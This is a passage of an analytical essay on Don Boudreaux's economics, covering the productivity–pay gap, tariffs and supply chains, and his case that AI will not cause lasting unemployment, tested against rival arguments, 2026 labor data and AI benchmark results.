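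Measurement still matters, as the Economic Policy Institute's revisions show. The 2015 paper reported that pay for production and nonsupervisory workers, about 80 percent of the private workforce, rose 9.2 percent from 1973 to 2014, while productivity rose 72 percent. The figures in the institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap*, updated in July 2026, imply that these workers' pay rose about 17 percent over the same years and productivity about 63 percent. The gap remains large. From the end of 1979 to early 2026, productivity rose 93 percent and these workers' pay 34 percent.

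The best reply available to Boudreaux's side comes from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, which objects that EPI compares the productivity of the whole economy with the pay of only some of its workers. Competition should tie a worker's pay to what that worker produces, not to the national average. If software engineers became much more productive and cooks did not, cooks' pay would lag behind average productivity even in a perfectly competitive market. EPI answers that even the lowest-paid workers have gained education and experience, so their productivity has probably risen. Neither side can easily measure what one cook or one manager adds to output.

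The remaining dispute is therefore about the causes of inequality. EPI blames policy, including weaker unions and a minimum wage that Congress raised less often. Another explanation is that technology and trade increased the value of some skills more than others. Boudreaux and Palagashvili's account of competition among employers doesn't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't easily explain the fall in labor's share of income after 2000.

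Boudreaux and Palagashvili also point out that the share of households with incomes above $100,000, in 2009 dollars, rose from 8.4 percent in 1975 to 20.1 percent in 2009, while the share at $50,000 or less fell from 58.4 to 50.1 percent. More wives were working for pay by 2009, but they reply that dishwashers and microwave ovens made this possible, so it too reflects a productive economy. That is a good argument that many families became better off, but a household can earn more by working more hours without any increase in hourly pay.

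### Tariffs and supply chains

Boudreaux's recent op-eds against tariffs include "Tariffs and Econ 101" in the Washington Post and "The Coming Republican Revolt Against Tariffs" in the Wall Street Journal. He explained his reasoning at more length in his speech on the economic scholar, where he discussed the idea that a country should make its own "critical" supplies.

Food is surely critical, he said, so suppose everyone agrees that this includes grain but not maple syrup. Farmers need tractors to grow grain, and tractors need tires, fuel pumps, and paint to keep them from rusting. Officials would have to decide which of these are critical, and then which of their inputs are. Even a tariff on tires alone would take business from some other American industry, because foreigners who sell tires to Americans use the dollars to buy American exports or to invest in the United States. Nobody can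 say in advance which industry would lose that business.

This is a strong argument against trying to bring whole supply chains home. A government with a narrower aim could stockpile an antibiotic, or pay for a second factory to make it, without deciding whether paint is critical. Companies that each choose the cheapest supplier may also give too little weight to the risk that a war would cut them all off at once.

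Boudreaux's main opponent in the speech is Oren Cass, who founded American Compass, a conservative group that favors industrial policy, or government efforts to steer investment toward chosen industries. Cass compares how the market directs investment to a "drunk donkey" and wants more Americans to work in manufacturing and fewer in finance. Boudreaux replies that prices and profits carry information from all over the world, while Cass has only a hunch. But Cass can answer that investors look for private profit, and that a factory may be worth more to its town than to its owners, without claiming to know more than the market about tires.

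When people say that markets don't work, Boudreaux likes to ask, "Compared to what?" He then compares life in capitalist countries with life in the thatched huts of the past and under communism. Cass proposes neither, so to answer him Boudreaux would have to compare market economies that have some industrial policy with those that have less.

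## Why does he think AI will not cause lasting unemployment, and is he right?

Boudreaux answers fears about AI much as he answers Cass, with a few principles from introductory economics. He has argued since at least 2015 that machines will eliminate particular jobs but will not cause lasting unemployment, meaning joblessness that persists because machines have replaced workers. So far, overall unemployment figures support his view. His arguments give much less reason for confidence about what the remaining jobs will pay.

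### His statements from 2015 to 2026

In April 2015 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned in the New York Times that the Industrial Revolution was only one example and did not guarantee anything about the future. Boudreaux replied that people had been adjusting to labor-saving technology since the wheel, the bucket and the domesticated ox. Another blog reposted his reply in *The machines are coming* (2015).

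Three years later a reader sent him an essay in which the physicist Stephen Hawking predicted that AI would destroy jobs deep into the middle classes. Boudreaux answered in *R.I.* (May 2018) that every baby adds to the world's stock of "real" intelligence, and that this had not thrown people out of work. In December 2019 a student asked how worried he was. Boudreaux replied in *I'm Still Not the Least Worried About AI Causing Lasting Unemployment* that he was not worried at all, for three reasons: robots are tools like any other, businesses adopt them when labor grows scarce, and a human-like robot is equivalent to one more worker.

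In his recent letters, he relies mainly on a fourth reason, that there will be work as long as people have unmet wants. He made this argument to the Wall Street Journal in August 2025 (*If ONLY An Earthly Heaven Were On the Horizon*) and again in February 2026 (*Unfortunately, AI Won't Cause Massive "Unemployment"*). In an October 2025 letter to the Washington Post (*Let's Worry About Heaven On Earth When That Prospect Is Closer*), he called it the "more fundamental point".

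Boudreaux has changed his emphasis as AI has improved, but not his position. He still compares AI to steam power and power looms. In these letters he doesn't mention any particular AI system or anything it can do, and his reasoning would be the same for a much weaker or stronger system, unless it could satisfy every human desire.

A search found no later letter from him on AI and jobs, and nothing by him on AI safety or regulation. Around the start of November 2026, he was posting about tariffs, Covid and wealth taxes in *Some Links* and the posts around it.

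### Robots as tools

Boudreaux takes from the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey the idea that every labor-saving device is a robot. A plow and a 3D printer both let fewer people produce the same output. People have adopted such devices for thousands of years without large numbers of them ending up permanently out of work. He concludes that if AI is another such device, it will not cause lasting mass unemployment either.

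His best example is farming. Boudreaux (2015) writes in *Robots Are Nothing New* that 75 percent of American jobs were on farms in 1800, but fewer than 1.5 percent of workers were on farms by 2015. The "robots" that replaced farm workers included tractors, fertilizer, refrigerators and sturdier shipping crates.

In a letter to the Washington Post, Boudreaux (2017) explained where displaced workers go. The columnist Robert Samuelson had written that fear of robots would be justified if companies saved the money that robots earned them instead of spending it. Boudreaux replied that companies could throw the extra profits into incinerators and people would still find work. The workers a robot displaces are a resource that entrepreneurs can hire for projects that were too expensive before. He added that prices must remain reasonably free to move. This condition is important because wages and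 prices adjust slowly in a recession, and people can be out of work for years in the meantime.

In 2023, the blogger Kevin Drum objected to someone else's version of this argument in *Please God, no more about the Luddites*. He wrote that the Industrial Revolution mostly replaced muscle, so people were still needed for their brains. An AI that could do anything a brain can do could also do any new job it created.

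Boudreaux's long list of inventions answers the complaint that there has been only one industrial revolution, but not Drum's main point. Every device on the list left most kinds of work to people. A tractor could take a farmhand's job, for example, but it could not keep the books at the tractor factory. The list is therefore poor evidence about the effects of a machine that could do most kinds of work.

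The word "lasting" also makes his claim easier to defend. A reader who commented on the 2015 letter pointed out that Britain was better off in 1860 than in 1790, but that its working class suffered greatly in between. Boudreaux could be right even if the adjustment to AI took that long.

### Which comes first, scarce labor or cheap machines?

Boudreaux gets his second reason from George Selgin, a monetary economist whose e-mail he published in *The Economic Logic of Robots* (2016). Selgin argues that inventing and building a machine takes effort and materials that people could use for something else. Businesses will therefore pay for a labor-saving machine mainly when labor becomes expensive, which happens in a free market when workers have better opportunities elsewhere. Since scarce labor is what leads businesses to adopt robots, the robots cannot be the cause of a labor surplus.

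Selgin blames minimum wages for making it look as though automation causes lasting unemployment. A minimum wage above the market level leaves some people without work and also gives employers a reason to buy machines, so unemployment and automation appear together even though neither causes the other.

There is good evidence that wages affect automation. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) linked records of robot imports to census data on American manufacturing plants from 1992 to 2021, and compared similar firms on either side of state borders. They found that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8 percent relative to the average. If 50 plants in 1,000 would otherwise have adopted robots, about 54 would.

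But an employer compares the price of labor with the price of a machine, and either can change. Suppose a worker costs $200 a day and a machine that does the same work costs $300. If wages rise to $320, the employer buys the machine, as Selgin expects. If wages stay at $200 and the machine falls to $20, the employer also buys it, but that purchase is no sign that workers have found anything better to do.

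Selgin's side can reply that developers consider wages when deciding what to invent. High salaries for programmers, for instance, make it worthwhile to build an AI that writes code. That is probably true, but once the software exists, copying it costs little, and companies can use it to replace people whose low pay would never have justified inventing it. In 2016 Boudreaux said only that his account "almost always" holds. His account fits a factory robot designed for one task better than it fits AI, which companies can apply to many tasks.

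### A robot as one more worker

Boudreaux's third reason is his own. He argues that no robot can be more like a human than a human is, so each person who joins the workforce is equivalent to a perfectly engineered robot. The workforce has grown enormously over the past few centuries without causing lasting unemployment, and he concludes that human-like robots should not cause it either.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there is a fixed amount of work to do. But new workers create demand by spending what they earn, while a robot's earnings go to its owner. Boudreaux could reply that owners also spend and invest, so the money still creates demand. But they may spend it on land or more machines, and how much reaches workers depends on whether workers can supply something the owners want more cheaply than a machine can.

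Speed is a bigger difference. In his reply about Hawking, Boudreaux says the amount of real intelligence on earth grew by 280 percent during Hawking's 76-year life. That is less than 2 percent a year, slow enough for people to build the farms, factories and schools that the newcomers needed. Raising a worker takes about twenty years, and the cost has not been falling. Thousands of copies of a piece of software can be running within minutes if there are computers for them, and the cost of each copy tends to fall.

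A person also needs enough pay to live on, while an owner will keep a machine running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Past population growth is therefore weak evidence about competition from machines that can run on a few dollars a day.

### Unmet wants

In his recent letters, Boudreaux argues that people create jobs because they want things and will pay others to provide them. He concludes that there will be demand for human labor as long as people have wants that machines cannot fully satisfy.

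Boudreaux replied to a Journal reader who worried that AI would produce plenty of goods but leave people without the income to buy them. He argued that if AI ends scarcity, prices will fall to zero and nobody will need an income. If it doesn't, people will still want things, and entrepreneurs will hire workers to provide them. He thinks ending scarcity is impossible but would celebrate it if it happened.

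The dilemma leaves out the case that worries most people. AI could make most goods and services very cheap while land and energy stay scarce and relatively few people own the machines. Someone who cannot afford rent has an unmet want, but that want creates no job unless somebody can pay to satisfy it. Boudreaux himself refers to the wants of "those who pay" in his October letter. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* says that advanced AI would change which kind of scarcity matters without ending scarcity.

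Comparative advantage gives Boudreaux his best reply, although he does not spell it out in these letters. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, does so in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he reposted in 2026. Smith imagines that a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor would produce only $200. If there is only that much computing power, the two produce the most value, $2,200, when the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, so the human keeps the job even though the AI is five times better at it.

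This works because computing power in the example is limited. Smith says people can keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, and he thinks the difficulty of making computer chips may be such a limit. But if data centers can grow simply by buying more energy and land, they will bid against people who need both to live. He compares this to the fate of horses, which were still good at pulling things after the motor vehicle arrived but needed city land and human care that had become more valuable in other uses. He now favors some legal limit on how much land and energy data centers take.

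*AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several advantages that people have and horses lacked: people can use new technology to become more productive, and they own the AIs and will spend some of the gains on things that other people make. A reader replied that comparative advantage guarantees work, but not enough pay to live on.

### A job at $20 a day

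An example with numbers illustrates the reader's distinction between having a job and earning a living. Suppose a machine does exactly the same work as a woman in a warehouse, and her employer can rent as many as it likes. The employer will pay her up to $200 a day when a machine costs $200 a day, but no more than $20 once the machine's price falls to $20.

Lower prices would make up for some of this. Suppose she used to spend $120 a day on goods that machines can now make for a tenth of the cost, and $80 on rent and energy, whose prices don't change.

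| Per day | Machine costs $200 | Machine costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Most an employer will pay her | $200 | $20 |
| Machine-made goods | $120 | $12 |
| Rent and energy | $80 | $80 |
| Cost of what she used to buy | $200 | $92 |

She still has a job, but she is $72 a day short of her old standard of living, even though most of what she buys costs 90 percent less. The shortfall would not matter if prices had fallen to zero, as in Boudreaux's letter, but in the example the goods that machines cannot make keep their price.

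She would be fine if she could move to better-paid work that machines cannot do cheaply, as farmhands did, or if she owned enough shares in the machines. The danger is greatest if machines become cheap substitutes for most kinds of work at about the same time. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* describes a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. Econlib adds that comparative advantage explains why both sides gain from trade, but not how they divide the gains. Boudreaux was similarly cautious about the bookkeeper's pay in his Cato essay.

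The minimum wage law could also leave her unemployed rather than poorly paid. At the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, an employer must pay $58 for an eight-hour day, so nobody could legally hire her for $20 a day. Selgin would say that the minimum wage caused her unemployment, and in a sense he would be right, but repealing it would only get her the job at $20 a day.

David Ricardo, the economist most closely associated with comparative advantage, had a similar worry two centuries ago. He added a chapter to his *Principles* arguing that machinery could often be "very injurious" to workers, according to a FEE article that is itself skeptical of the current alarm.

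### Jobs in 2026

The overall figures show little sign of the unemployment that Boudreaux's opponents fear. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) used the government's monthly household survey to sort American workers into five groups by how exposed their occupations are to AI. Since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, the most exposed group should have done worse. Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, also found no material rise in American unemployment from AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. McCrory's finding is in tension with the repeated warnings about AI and jobs from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive.

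But unemployment rates by occupation can miss two groups. People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, and graduates who have never had a job have no previous occupation to be counted under.

The strongest evidence against Boudreaux concerns young workers. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported on payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to employment in less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The researchers allowed for events that affected a whole company, so a few struggling employers cannot explain the result. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, cited such research in February 2026, naming software development and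 customer service. He warned that starting a career in a weak job market can reduce a person's earnings for years, Fortune (2026) reports.

AI may not be the main cause. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, said that job creation and labor force growth had both been near zero over the previous year. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) points out that seasonal hiring of teenagers had slowed sharply even in industries that AI barely affects. A general slowdown in hiring hurts young people most because they are looking for their first jobs. It explains less well why young people in occupations exposed to AI did worse than those in other occupations.

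None of this contradicts Boudreaux yet, since a few bad years for young programmers are not lasting unemployment. But his confidence about the future is now less common among economists. According to the AP, hundreds of them signed a letter in July 2026 saying that AI could bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards, and that institutions "must act now". Platformer reports that the signatories included Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who had been skeptical about AI. In a Wall Street Journal survey a month earlier, eight of 16 leading economists expected no net change in jobs and five expected losses. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who won the Nobel Prize in 2025, is closer to Boudreaux. He worries more about a shortage of workers than about technological unemployment, according to The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the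 Risk of 'White-Collar Bloodbath'?* (2025).

Economists can also build models in which Boudreaux is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) presents one in which AI learns from workers, makes them more productive, and replaces them if they and their employers cannot agree on new terms. With numbers chosen to match the American economy, productivity triples but employment falls 23 percent, with half of the drop in the first five years. In another possible outcome of the same model, AI keeps improving without limit and employment grows. The model is a useful counterexample to the idea that greater productivity must preserve jobs, but it does not measure actual job losses.

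Employment figures show what companies have done with AI so far, and they may lag well behind what it can do. The Remote Labor Index tests AI's abilities more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

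The best agent still fell short on almost 59 percent of the projects, and the index leaves out nursing, plumbing and everything else that people must do in person. That leaves enough unmet wants to support Boudreaux's argument. But the share of projects that machines could do rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. American farming, by contrast, took two centuries to release most of its workers, and many of them never had to change occupations because their children took the new jobs. A freelance designer who retrains this year has to guess which work machines will still do badly when she finishes.
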